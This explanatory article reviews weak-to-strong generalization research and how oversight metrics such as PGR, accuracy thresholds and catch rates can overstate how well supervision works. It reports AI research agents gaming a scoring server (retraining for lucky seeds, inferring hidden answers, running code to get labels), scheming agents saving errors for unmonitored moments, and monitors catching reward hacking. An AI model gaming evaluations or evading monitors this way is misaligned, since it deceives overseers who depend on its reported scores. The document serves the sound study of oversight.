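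EleutherAI also warns that weak-to-strong training isn't a complete solution to oversight. Even if a student has learned the right thing, someone has to confirm it using a more reliable source of truth than the supervisor's labels.

### Newer models and harder tasks

Later studies mostly confirm that students can beat their supervisors, but a PGR of 0.8 has been hard to reproduce. Lang and colleagues tested Qwen-14B on three of the original language tasks. They compared ordinary training, the confidence loss and their own selective method, in which the student uses its own answer when it probably knows the right one and the supervisor's label otherwise.

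| Supervisor and task | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, science | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, yes-or-no questions | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2, common sense | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B, science | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.8B, yes-or-no questions | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B, common sense | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

The selective method was the best in every row, but it had help that the other methods didn't. The student trained on another dataset with correct answers to learn when its own answers were likely to be right. The confidence loss left the student less accurate than GPT-2 in the second row. Training a student to favour its own predictions can also make it more confident in its mistakes.

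Goel and colleagues ran a broader test with 12 pairs of models and 15 of the original tasks, also using the confidence loss. On average, supervisors were right 79.2% of the time, students 82.5% and ceiling models 86.3%, for a PGR of 0.46. They also calculated that a student could reach 89.2% if it combined everything the ceiling model and the supervisor had learned. With that as the ceiling, PGR falls to 0.33. The usual ceiling is only what the strong model learns by itself from correct answers, so a student can in principle exceed it.

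On newer tests of chat preferences, maths and code, most of the existing methods Wen and colleagues tried recovered around 20% of the performance gap.

All of these students had 14 billion parameters or fewer. The confidence loss worked best on GPT-4, so a larger student might still reach 0.8. But Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If students gain most from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own, this trend could make weak-to-strong training less effective over time.

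Some of the largest improvements have come on harder reasoning tasks, but with different methods and reference points. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that improving both the labels and the questions raised PGR well above that of ordinary weak-to-strong training. Its supervisors were ready-made chat models, not small models trained for the task, so its floor is not directly comparable with the original experiment's.

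In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), students learned from a smaller model's written reasoning, not just its answers. Supervisors that reasoned in a structured way helped even when their final answers were often wrong. The reference point was a student trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and earns rewards for good answers.

On difficult problems, the student may already be better than its supervisor before training starts. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the student scored 56.7% on a maths competition before training, and its supervisor scored 51.3%. Training the student to imitate the supervisor lowered the student's score to about 50%. In a case like this, a PGR of 0 would mean that supervision had made the student worse.

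The researchers then changed what the student learned from. The supervisor had itself improved through reinforcement learning, so they compared it with its earlier version:

**Reward = log(probability under the improved supervisor) − log(probability under the earlier version)**

The student received a reward for steps that the supervisor had become more likely to take and a penalty for steps it had become less likely to take. Its score rose to 63.1%, almost 12 points above the supervisor's. Feng and colleagues wanted to make training cheaper and did not calculate a PGR, but their result shows that a weak model can be a useful teacher for a stronger one, even when the stronger model would perform worse by copying it.

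## How can a high recovered share hide weak oversight?

A student with a PGR of 0.8 might be wrong on 6% of questions or on 60%. PGR is a share of a gap, so we can't calculate the error rate from it unless we know the scores at both ends of the gap.

### The errors that remain

The student's errors have two sources. Some are errors that the strong model would make even after training on correct answers. The rest come from the part of the gap that weak supervision failed to close. Rearranging the definition of PGR gives the student's performance:

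**Achieved performance = ceiling − (1 − PGR) × (ceiling − floor)**

Subtracting this from 1 gives the error rate:

**Remaining error = (1 − ceiling) + (1 − PGR) × (ceiling − floor)**

The four invented students below all have a PGR of 0.8.

| Floor | Ceiling | Errors the ceiling model also makes | Errors from the unrecovered gap | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 5% | 1% | 6% |
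| 75% | 95% | 5% | 4% | 9% |
| 55% | 95% | 5% | 8% | 13% |
| 55% | 75% | 25% | 4% | 29% |

In the first three rows, the ceiling stays the same and the gap widens because the supervisor gets worse. The third student makes more than twice as many mistakes as the first.

The last two rows show what could happen if models improve and their supervisors don't. When the ceiling rises from 75% to 95%, the student's error rate falls from 29% to 13%. Weak supervision causes 4 of the 29 points before the rise and 8 of the 13 after it, so it can become the main source of error even when PGR stays constant.

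The same thing happens in real experiments. When Lang and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with a better supervisor, PGR on the science questions hardly changed, but the student's error rate fell from 22.1% to 11.9%.

### Lowering the floor

Suppose a student is right 85% of the time and its ceiling is 95%. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time, PGR is 5/15, or 0.33. If another supervisor is right only 60% of the time and the student does just as well, PGR is 25/35, or 0.71. PGR more than doubles, but the student's error rate is still 15%. This could easily happen when the student relies mostly on what it had already learned.

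The floor also depends on how researchers test the supervisor. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, a small chat model got 74.8% of school maths problems right when it reasoned step by step, but only 14.6% when it answered directly. A student trained on its written reasoning scored 75.2%, and the ceiling was 80.4%, so the PGR was 0.07. If the researchers had taken the floor from the direct answers and changed nothing else, the PGR would have been 0.92. They didn't make this mistake, and one so large would be easy to notice. It would be much harder to notice if the supervisor's prompt were only slightly worse than the student's.

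### Doing without the weak labels

A student can beat its supervisor even if the supervisor wasn't useful. The student might have done better with no extra training, as some of the chess students did, or by learning from the correct answers that the researchers used to train the supervisor.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, propose a measure for this second possibility:

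**Outperforming ratio = error of the strong model trained on the small correct set / error of the strong model trained on weak labels**

Error here means the average squared distance from the true value. The weak labels are worth having if the ratio is above 1, but below 1, training the strong model directly on the small set would be more accurate and cheaper.

Dong and colleagues analyse a simplified version of fine-tuning, in which each model predicts a number from a limited set of features. The supervisor trains on a small set of labels that are correct except for random noise, and it picks up some of that noise as error. The student copies the error in the features it shares with the supervisor. The error in the supervisor's other features acts like random noise in the student's training and averages out over many weak labels.

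The table applies their formulas to a supervisor with 200 features and a student with 100, as in their simulations. It assumes 400 labels in the small set and 10,000 weak labels, and gives errors as multiples of the noise in the small set. (It leaves out a smaller source of error, the inability of either model to fit the task perfectly.)

| | 10 shared features | 90 shared features |
|---|---|---|
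| Supervisor | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Strong model trained on weak labels | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Strong model trained on the small set | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Ceiling | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| PGR | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Outperforming ratio | 5.6 | 0.73 |

A PGR of 0.55 would count as a success in most weak-to-strong experiments, but the strong model in the right-hand column would have done better without the supervisor. In the simulations by Dong and colleagues, the student also beat its supervisor but lost to the model trained on the small set when there were many shared features. When there were few, the student beat both until the small set grew large enough for direct training to win.

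How much a ratio below 1 matters depends on what the supervisor represents. If it represents human judgment, there may be no set of correct answers to train the strong model on instead. But people can reliably answer some easier questions, and a developer could train on only those. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess. Models trained on correct solutions to easy puzzles did well overall, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than models without that training.

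When Burns and colleagues put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, their largest models did about as well on many language tasks as they did after fine-tuning on correct labels. The researchers suspect that prompting worked unusually well because the models had already seen similar tasks in their training text. Still, a high PGR on such a task is less impressive if five correct answers would have worked nearly as well as thousands of weak labels.

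### Ceilings that are too low

The ceiling is one model's score after one kind of training, though it is meant to represent everything the strong model knows about the task. On a selection of language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared two ways of training on correct labels. Fine-tuning the whole model gave an average accuracy of 82%, and fitting a simple classifier to its internal states gave 72%. Suppose the supervisor is right 62% of the time and the student 70%. PGR is then 0.8 with the 72% ceiling and 0.4 with the 82% ceiling.

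A less capable student can also have the higher PGR. This happened in the picture-recognition experiment by Burns and colleagues, where the less accurate student had a much lower ceiling.

If the ceiling is low enough, PGR goes above 1. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports several such results from a method with two stages:

1. The supervisor answers each question ten times, and the student trains only on questions where enough of the answers agree.
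2. The trained student answers the discarded questions, and its most consistent answers go into the training set for a final round.

On a set of hard maths problems, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters supervised a student model with 67 billion. The supervisor scored 11.4%, the ceiling model 19.6% and the best student 21.8%. This gives a PGR of 1.27, but the best student still got 78.2% of the problems wrong.

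A PGR above 1 can be correct, since a supervisor can pass on knowledge that the student lacks. But it does show that the strong model could do better than the ceiling. One possible reason is that the students trained on reasoning written by models, which may be easier for another model to learn from than the reference solutions. The form of the answers did matter on the school maths problems, where the ceiling was 80.4% after training on worked solutions and 30.9% after training on bare answers.

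The remedy is to train the ceiling model as carefully as the student, as Burns and colleagues did in their reward-modelling experiment.

### Small and negative gaps

With a gap of only 2 points, one extra point of accuracy adds 0.5 to PGR, so ordinary noise can change the score greatly.

The DeepSeek results came from 500 problems with a gap of 8.2 points, so each problem was worth about 0.024 of PGR. Chance alone would typically move a score of around 20% by 1.8 points either way, more than a fifth of the gap. When the researchers repeated the test with 5,000 problems, one student's accuracy fell from 21.2% to 20.0% and its PGR from 1.20 to 0.99. They concluded that the smaller test was reliable enough. This seems fair for accuracy, but the student's PGR went from clearly above the ceiling to just below it.

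Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, report accuracy beside PGR, so readers can see what happens when the gap is small. These are four of their results:

| Supervisor and student | Task | Floor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B | School maths | 5.8% | 6.5% | 7.4% | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | School maths | 11.6% | 9.2% | 12.6% | −2.43 |
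| Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B | Ethics | 79.0% | 60.5% | 86.5% | −2.44 |
| Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | Common sense | 89.4% | 90.0% | 89.1% | Invalid |

The first student recovered over two-fifths of the gap but still got 93.5% of the problems wrong. The second and third have almost the same PGR, but one was 2.4 points worse than its supervisor and the other was 18.5 points worse.

In the last row, the supervisor was better than the ceiling model, so the gap is negative. The student beat both, but the formula would give it a PGR of about −2. Another student in the same experiment scored 86.6%, worse than both, and would get about +9. Guo and Yang rightly treat PGR as invalid here.

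The ceilings on school maths are also suspiciously low. Llama 3 8B reached only 12.6% after training on correct answers, while the chat version of the same model scored 74.8% on problems from the same collection as a supervisor in the two-stage study. The chat version had much more training, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but 12.6% probably still understates what Llama 3 8B could do on school maths.

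Extreme values also distort averages. If a method has a PGR of 0.5 on five tasks and −2.43 on a sixth, its average is about 0.01. A median is much safer, and Burns and colleagues used one for their language tasks.

### Choosing results with the answer key

Even with a sound floor and ceiling, PGR can be too high if researchers use the correct answers to choose which version of the student to report. The temptation is greatest in weak-to-strong training because the student's accuracy often rises at first, as the labels bring out what it already knows, and then falls as it starts to learn the supervisor's mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, Burns and colleagues often saw this decline begin before the student had been through the training data once.

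"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports how much the performance gap recovered (PGR) rises when a researcher uses the correct answers to the test questions to choose when to stop training. On the language tasks, this raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with the end of training, for example from 0.45 to 0.60. A legitimate rule, which used the weak labels to decide when to stop, gained only about 5 points. On reward modelling, stopping at the best moment gained about 5 points. Combined with the extra training on conversations, it brought PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, which would have made the weakest of the paper's three settings look about as good as the others.

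Burns and colleagues call this kind of stopping "cheating" and say it is not a valid method, because it uses answers that a weak supervisor lacks. They report it to show how much the student overfit to bad labels. Their confidence loss reduced this overfitting. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, perfect stopping beat the legitimate rule by 15 points with ordinary training, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss.

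Other choices can depend on the answer key in less visible ways. Burns and colleagues scored their student models against the correct answers many times while developing their methods. To limit the effect, they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of development.

In the two-stage DeepSeek study, the researchers had to choose how often the supervisor's answers must agree before the student learned from them. After the first stage, PGR on the hard maths problems was 1.20 with a 30% threshold and 0.07 with a 90% threshold. For Llama 3, the best first-stage threshold on the same problems was 70%. The researchers tried 20 combinations of settings for DeepSeek and reported the best, which had a PGR of 1.27. They acknowledge that they have no automatic way to choose the setting, so a developer without the correct answers could have picked a setting with a much lower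 PGR.

### Nine agents trying to raise PGR

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen and colleagues made PGR itself the target, and their nine AI agents raised it from 0.23, the best that two of the researchers had managed, to 0.97. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and the student one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people had preferred. The researchers had tuned four known methods by hand:

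- training on all the weak labels
- training only on the labels the supervisor was confident about
- drawing answers out of the strong model without using labels
- training the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor

The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which together worked for 800 hours and cost about $18,000. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting idea, and they shared findings and code. Without the different starting ideas, the agents settled on similar approaches and reached almost three times the human score.

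Some of the methods relied heavily on the student's own knowledge. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how reliable each weak label was and used the student's preference where the label seemed unreliable. Another, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's internal states for a pattern that separated true from false, and used the weak labels partly to work out which side of the pattern meant true. These are reasonable ways to draw out what a strong model knows, but PGR doesn't show how much of the result came from the supervisor.

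The agents never saw the correct answers, but they could send their predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents tune their methods on the test. Limiting submissions stopped the abuses only when the limit was extremely strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With any practical limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and found the same shortcuts.

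The agents took several kinds of shortcut. Some trained many copies of a model that differed only by chance, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next. Some worked out a few of the hidden answers from changes in the score. In the maths task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. In the coding task, where the student had to judge whether programs were correct, agents found patterns in which model had written each program, or ran the programs to see whether they worked.

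Running the programs is the clearest example of how a high PGR can mislead. It produces accurate labels, so PGR should be close to 1, but those labels don't depend on the supervisor's judgment or the student's knowledge. The researchers had not predicted any of these shortcuts, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used shortcuts.

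The PGR of 0.97 is from the chat task, which the researchers chose for the main search because it was harder to cheat on. Luck is very unlikely to explain most of the rise from 0.23, but some of it may come from picking the best of many attempts on the same test. The error rate also can't be worked out from the PGR alone. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a student with a PGR of 0.97 would still be wrong on 20.6% of the comparisons.

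### Does the method work anywhere else?

Wen and colleagues tested two of the chat methods on maths and code. They could adjust the settings for the new tasks but could not add or remove any part of the method. According to Anthropic, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the best human-tuned result. The second method had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It relied on the answers the strong model gave before training, which were much less accurate for code than for maths.

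This is better evidence than the original 0.97, because the agents had not developed the methods on these tasks. Separate test questions for the same task were a weaker check, because on maths and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the harder questions the researchers had set aside to catch them.

In the hardest test, Anthropic's production training, the method with a PGR of 0.78 gained only half a point, which was within the noise. The method uses the strong model's own preferences to correct bad labels, so those preferences must be clear. The team looked for them by asking Claude Sonnet 4 to choose between reply A and reply B in a single word, but the preferences it showed were too weak to correct much.

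Wen and colleagues suspect that this simple way of asking was to blame. They had not tried letting the model reason before choosing, or more detailed ways of scoring the two replies. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models they were developed on. Both explanations could be right, and one failed attempt isn't enough to distinguish them.

### Using a perfect score as the ceiling

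A follow-up in August 2026 avoided several of these problems by changing both reference points. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to train small, openly available models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour. These included deception, inventing facts and telling users what they want to hear. Three to five public tests measured each behaviour, and the score on each test was:

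**Share of the gap closed = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)**

This measure has the same form as PGR, but the floor is the untrained model's score and the ceiling is a perfect score of 1. A method that makes the model worse gets a negative share, regardless of how a weaker model scores. Because the ceiling is fixed, a poorly trained ceiling model can't inflate the share, and the share can't exceed 1. The researchers also left out tests on which the untrained model already scored 90% or more, so the gap between floor and ceiling was always more than 10 percentage points.

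With a perfect ceiling, the first part of the remaining-error formula disappears:

**Remaining error = (1 − share closed) × (1 − untrained model's score)**

The starting score still matters. Closing 80% of the gap to a perfect score leaves an error rate of 16% if the model started at 20% accuracy, and 3% if it started at 85%.

The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. On deception, Anthropic reports an average of 85% over several runs, compared with 20% for the proposals of six experienced safety researchers. The comparison is unfair to the researchers, who could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and Chen and colleagues say this biases it upwards.

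This study had more safeguards than the April study. The agents never saw the test questions, and they did not know that each behaviour had one further test. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten of these hidden tests. A monitoring model also flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, an agent had trained the same model again, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

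The share of the gap closed doesn't measure the harm a method does to a model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a loss of up to about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods made the models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and still passed the check.

Using a perfect score as the ceiling also loses one of PGR's advantages, because a model that closes only 26% of the gap may be incapable of doing better. Public tests scored the models directly, so most of this study provides little evidence about whether a weak supervisor's judgments are good enough to train on.

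In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Within 60 hours, its best data had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. With the released version as the ceiling, the PGR would be 0.65/0.72, or about 0.90. This fairly measures how close Sonnet 5 came to Anthropic's own training, but it leaves out the 28% of the gap that Anthropic's training had not closed either.

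## Is a fixed level of accuracy a safer standard?

An overseer can have a large uplift or a high PGR and still make many mistakes. A fixed level of accuracy limits the mistakes directly. If the requirement is 95%, no more than 50 judgments in a thousand can be wrong, whatever the overseer's accuracy was without help. This is the main argument for the standard, because the harm comes from the errors that get through. A security hole that a reviewer misses does the same damage even if reviewers used to miss twice as many.

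Regulators of other dangerous technologies set risk limits that don't depend on how much safety has improved. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) cites two American examples: a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour for aircraft and a core-damage rate below 1 in 10,000 per year for nuclear reactors.

But these limits apply to accidents. To turn them into limits on wrong judgments, someone has to know how many judgments there will be and how much harm a wrong one can do. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while AI triples the number of applications, so harmful approvals rise by half.

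Buhl and colleagues show how a developer might work backwards from a harm to the accuracy needed to prevent it. They assume that every remaining error has the worst possible result, because a scheming agent could save its errors for places where human judges can't catch them. They then ask how many bad actions, *Z*, the agent would need to sabotage a piece of research. If the agent takes *n* actions in a run and has an error rate of ε, the expected number of bad actions is *n* × ε, which has to stay well below *Z*. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions and sabotage takes 50. An error rate of 0.1% gives about 10 bad actions, which may be tolerable, but 1% gives about 100, so an agent that was right 99% of the time would be far too dangerous in this setting.

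### One overseer, two scores

An overseer's accuracy depends partly on the model. Let *q* be how often the model is right, *r* how often the overseer accepts its right answers and *d* how often the overseer catches its wrong ones:

**Accuracy = q × r + (1 − q) × d**

The table compares an overseer who always agrees with one who accepts 93% of right answers and catches 60% of wrong ones.

| | Model right 95% of the time | Model right 60% of the time |
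|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always agreeing | 95% | 60% |
| Accuracy of checking | 91% | 80% |
| Errors let through per 1,000 answers, always agreeing | 50 | 400 |
| Errors let through per 1,000 answers, checking | 20 | 160 |

If 92% accuracy were required, then with the better model the overseer who catches nothing would pass and the one who catches most of the errors would fail. The overseer who checks is more accurate only when the model is right less than about 90% of the time.

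This overseer is equally good in both columns but scores almost 12 points lower with the worse model. The lower score is partly fair, because letting through 160 errors is worse than letting through 20. But a developer with a good enough model can meet an accuracy requirement without any oversight.

Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *EnterpriseVal*, a framework for testing AI systems in companies, use a more relevant figure:

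**Errors that get through = model's error rate × (1 − catch rate)**

The catch rate is *d* in the accuracy formula. With the better model, errors that get through make up 5% of answers if the overseer always agrees and 2% if the overseer checks, so this measure correctly ranks checking above always agreeing. However, an overseer who rejected everything would let through no errors, so a requirement would also have to limit how many right answers the overseer rejects.

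### Counting both kinds of mistake

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the less vigilant judge scores higher on accuracy. Two judges at Meta looked for safety violations in the same 1,000 samples, 83 of which contained one. The last column shows the results for a hypothetical judge who never reported a violation.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Reports nothing |
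|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 | 47 | 0 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% | 50% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of *r* and *d*. An overseer who always agrees scores 50% however good the model is, and the overseer in the earlier example scores 76.5% with either model. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing the judges used to compare how often different models misbehave.

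Balanced accuracy is less suitable as a safety requirement because it gives equal weight to missing errors and rejecting right answers. An overseer who catches 99% of errors and accepts 79% of right answers has a balanced accuracy of 89%. So does one who catches 79% of errors and accepts 99% of right answers, but the second lets through 21 times as many errors. A separate minimum for the catch rate would avoid this.

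Even the catch rate may change between the test and real use. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare errors. People who catch 60% of errors when half the answers are wrong may catch a much smaller share when only one in a hundred is wrong.

### Easy questions and faulty answer keys

The same accuracy can also mean different things on different tests. Someone who knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 70% on questions with two options, but would need to know 60% of the answers to get the same score on questions with four. Easy questions can have a larger effect. If 80% of the questions are so easy that everyone gets them right, an overseer who tosses a coin on the rest will score 90%.

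The FindTheFlaws collection by Recchia and colleagues contains easy and hard material. Judges first say whether a piece of reasoning is correct or flawed, then identify the error if there is one. The first task uses an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of correct work that the judge accepts with the share of accepted work that is correct. The "all correct" column shows the F1 score a judge would get by calling everything correct, calculated from the published numbers of correct and flawed items.

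| | F1, best model | F1, expert | F1, "all correct" | Error identified, best model | Error identified, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 82% | 85% |
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about Python programs | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but wrong reasons | – | – | – | 40% | 26% |

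The Python programs are now too easy to be a very useful test of whether a strong model can judge. The best model and the experts both score close to perfect, so meeting a requirement of 0.95 would be little evidence of how well a model judges harder code. On surgery, a score of 0.94 is less impressive than it sounds, because calling every sentence correct already scores 0.81.

The arguments in the last row are much harder, and the best model identified the problem in only 40% of them. Human experts often disagreed about the questions, so some may not have a clear answer. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

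Faulty questions are another problem. Expert annotators marked only 222 of the 319 medical exam items as reliable, meaning the question and its options were unambiguous and ready to use. They marked 1,266 of the 1,296 Python programs as reliable. The adversarial selection of the medical questions may have picked out bad questions along with hard ones. Recchia and colleagues left the unreliable items out of their results, but a test without this check might include many such items.

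If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, an overseer who is always right will score 97%, while one who makes the same mistakes as the key will score 100%. The mistakes could match if one model wrote the key and a similar model did the overseeing. A requirement of 99% would fail the overseer who is always right and pass the one who shares the key's mistakes.

### Choosing the threshold after the results

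A threshold is also easy to meet if someone chooses it after seeing the score. An overseer who is 91% accurate looks adequate if the requirement is then set at 90%. Ali and colleagues complain that companies often set thresholds for their internal evaluations after the fact and leave out sample sizes. In their framework, the people responsible for the business, the model and the risk agree on two thresholds in advance, a minimum and a stricter target. A system that falls between the two can go into use only with extra safeguards, such as more review. The decision is based on the pessimistic end of the score's uncertainty range, not the score itself.

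Their pilot in a global bank shows that agreeing on thresholds early isn't enough. AI drafts of credit memos had to contain more than 50% of the key points, with a target of 55%. The two models scored 99% and 96%, so these thresholds were too low to be a serious test. Another measure had a target looser than its minimum. On a third, one model scored exactly 80% when the target was more than 80%, and nobody could tell whether this narrow miss meant anything because the pilot had not recorded sample sizes. All of these thresholds applied to the drafts, not to the people reviewing them, but thresholds for overseers could go wrong in the same ways.

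A developer can also change a threshold later. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that Anthropic or another leading lab would modify or otherwise get around a risk threshold if a model crossed it but seemed harmless. Mowshowitz accepts that good evidence can justify looser rules, but thinks the bar for loosening them should be much higher than it is, especially when the change responds to something about to happen.

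### How many judgments a threshold needs

A high score on a small test is weak evidence of high accuracy. Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that an overseer is at least 99% accurate. If the true accuracy were only 99%, the chance of *n* correct judgments in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. That chance has to be 5% or less:

**0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299**

The developer therefore needs 299 judgments without a single error. The number rises quickly with the requirement:

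| Required accuracy | Judgments needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

A single error would raise the number of judgments needed to show 99% accuracy from 299 to 473. The test is also hard to pass, since even an overseer who was 99.9% accurate would make at least one error in 299 judgments about a quarter of the time.

Most experiments on human overseers are too small to show that they meet a strict accuracy requirement. Even if a group's vote in the first sandwiching experiment had been right on all 100 questions, the result would have supported only a claim of at least about 97% accuracy.

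The calculation assumes that the judgments are independent. If 299 judgments concern ten long documents, a reviewer who misunderstands one document may get many of the judgments about it wrong. Ali and colleagues therefore calculate uncertainty by document when several items come from the same document.

A required catch rate takes much more work to test. To show that an overseer catches 99% of errors, a developer has to test it on 299 errors and have it catch every one. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, finding that many errors means collecting about 30,000 answers and having someone more reliable than the overseer check them. Planting errors on purpose takes much less work.

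### How often overseers notice planted errors

*Time to REFLECT* (2026), from Yale University and IBM Research, tests AI judges on the work of research agents, AI systems that search for information and write reports about it. The researchers copied 472 examples of this work and planted one error in each copy. Two annotators checked every pair. The judge scored the original and the copy separately, and passed only if it gave the original a higher score.

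| Where the error was | Pairs | Best judge | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 140 | 45.7% | 37.1% | 19.3% |
| Use of tools, such as search | 132 | 54.5% | 50.8% | 53.0% |
| Final report | 200 | 47.5% | 38.0% | 35.0% |

These results are poor, but a judge can score below 50% without doing worse than guessing, because a tie counts as a failure. A judge that gave everything the same score would get 0%. Some judges may have noticed an error but not thought it serious enough to lower the score. Judges also don't have to accept or reject anything in this test, so its results aren't strictly catch rates.

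Judges did better when they looked at one step or passage at a time. GPT-5.4's score rose from 37.1% to 55.7% on reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9% on reports. The kind of error mattered even more. GPT-5.4 passed on 10 of the 11 pairs in which the agent had chosen the wrong tool, but on only 20 of the 54 in which the agent's sources didn't support what it said. The same judge would have had a higher average on a test with more wrong-tool errors. Stronger models have come out since, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

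Ali and colleagues call the human reviewer's catch rate the least-studied quantity in the literature. They hypothesize that it is below 70% for fluent drafts with citations and falls as the drafts improve, but they haven't tested this.

The apparent catch rates were well below 70% in both *EduPanel* (44%) and the first *Confirmation bias* experiment (37.5%). *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. It attributes 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance to automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion. This suggests that many of the errors came from trusting the AI too much, but the figure isn't a catch rate because it leaves out cases where clinicians rejected bad advice.

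Planted errors may also be unlike the ones that matter most. Recchia and colleagues warn that the errors in their collection may differ from those a deceptive model would make. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that a limited amount of expensive oversight will probably prevent harm in the average case but may not prevent rare failures that do significant harm. An overseer could meet a requirement for average accuracy and still miss all of these rare failures.

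### Has anyone published a required accuracy?

The safety cases and laboratory documents described below discuss how well oversight has to work, but none states a required accuracy.

Buhl and colleagues represent the agent's permitted error rate with a letter and don't give it a value. Their argument also requires the people who judge the debates to be reliable enough. Random errors should average out during training, so their concern is systematic error, such as a bias that the debaters can exploit. They leave open how low systematic error has to be. This is reasonable in a sketch of a future argument, but a developer can't yet use it to decide whether a particular group of judges is good enough.

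*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) finds that Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming doesn't adequately specify what the oversight would consist of in practice. Without that, there is no definite process to test for accuracy.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) tries to fix a related weakness. Its example safety case, for a company called RobotCorp, inherited Google DeepMind's assumption that a company's oversight would work as well against an AI system as against human employees. The example drops this assumption because it "lacks any quantification" and no measurement could count against it. It instead claims that the checks detect at least *E* of the attempts that a stated kind of adversary would make, with a false-alarm rate the developers can work with. This is a much better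 form for a requirement because it covers both kinds of mistake and names the adversary, but *E* has no value yet.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has the closest thing to a published number, though from a less dangerous setting in which people and AI review tenders together. Its safety case used a limit, fixed in advance, of 5% on the inconsistency rate. The researchers observed a rate of 2.8% and were 95% confident that the true rate was below the limit. However, the comparison was with how much human reviewers vary, not with correct decisions, so the system could still pass if the AI and the people consistently made the same mistake.

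The law doesn't specify how often overseers must be right either. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* summarises it, requires the people overseeing a high-risk system to be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. For many high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, these obligations won't apply until December 2027.

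Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports a measured detection rate. While training Claude Mythos Preview, the company used AI monitoring to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. When the company tested a key part of the monitoring on realistic examples, that part detected about 90% of the hacks often enough that they would have counted as a severe issue had they appeared in training.

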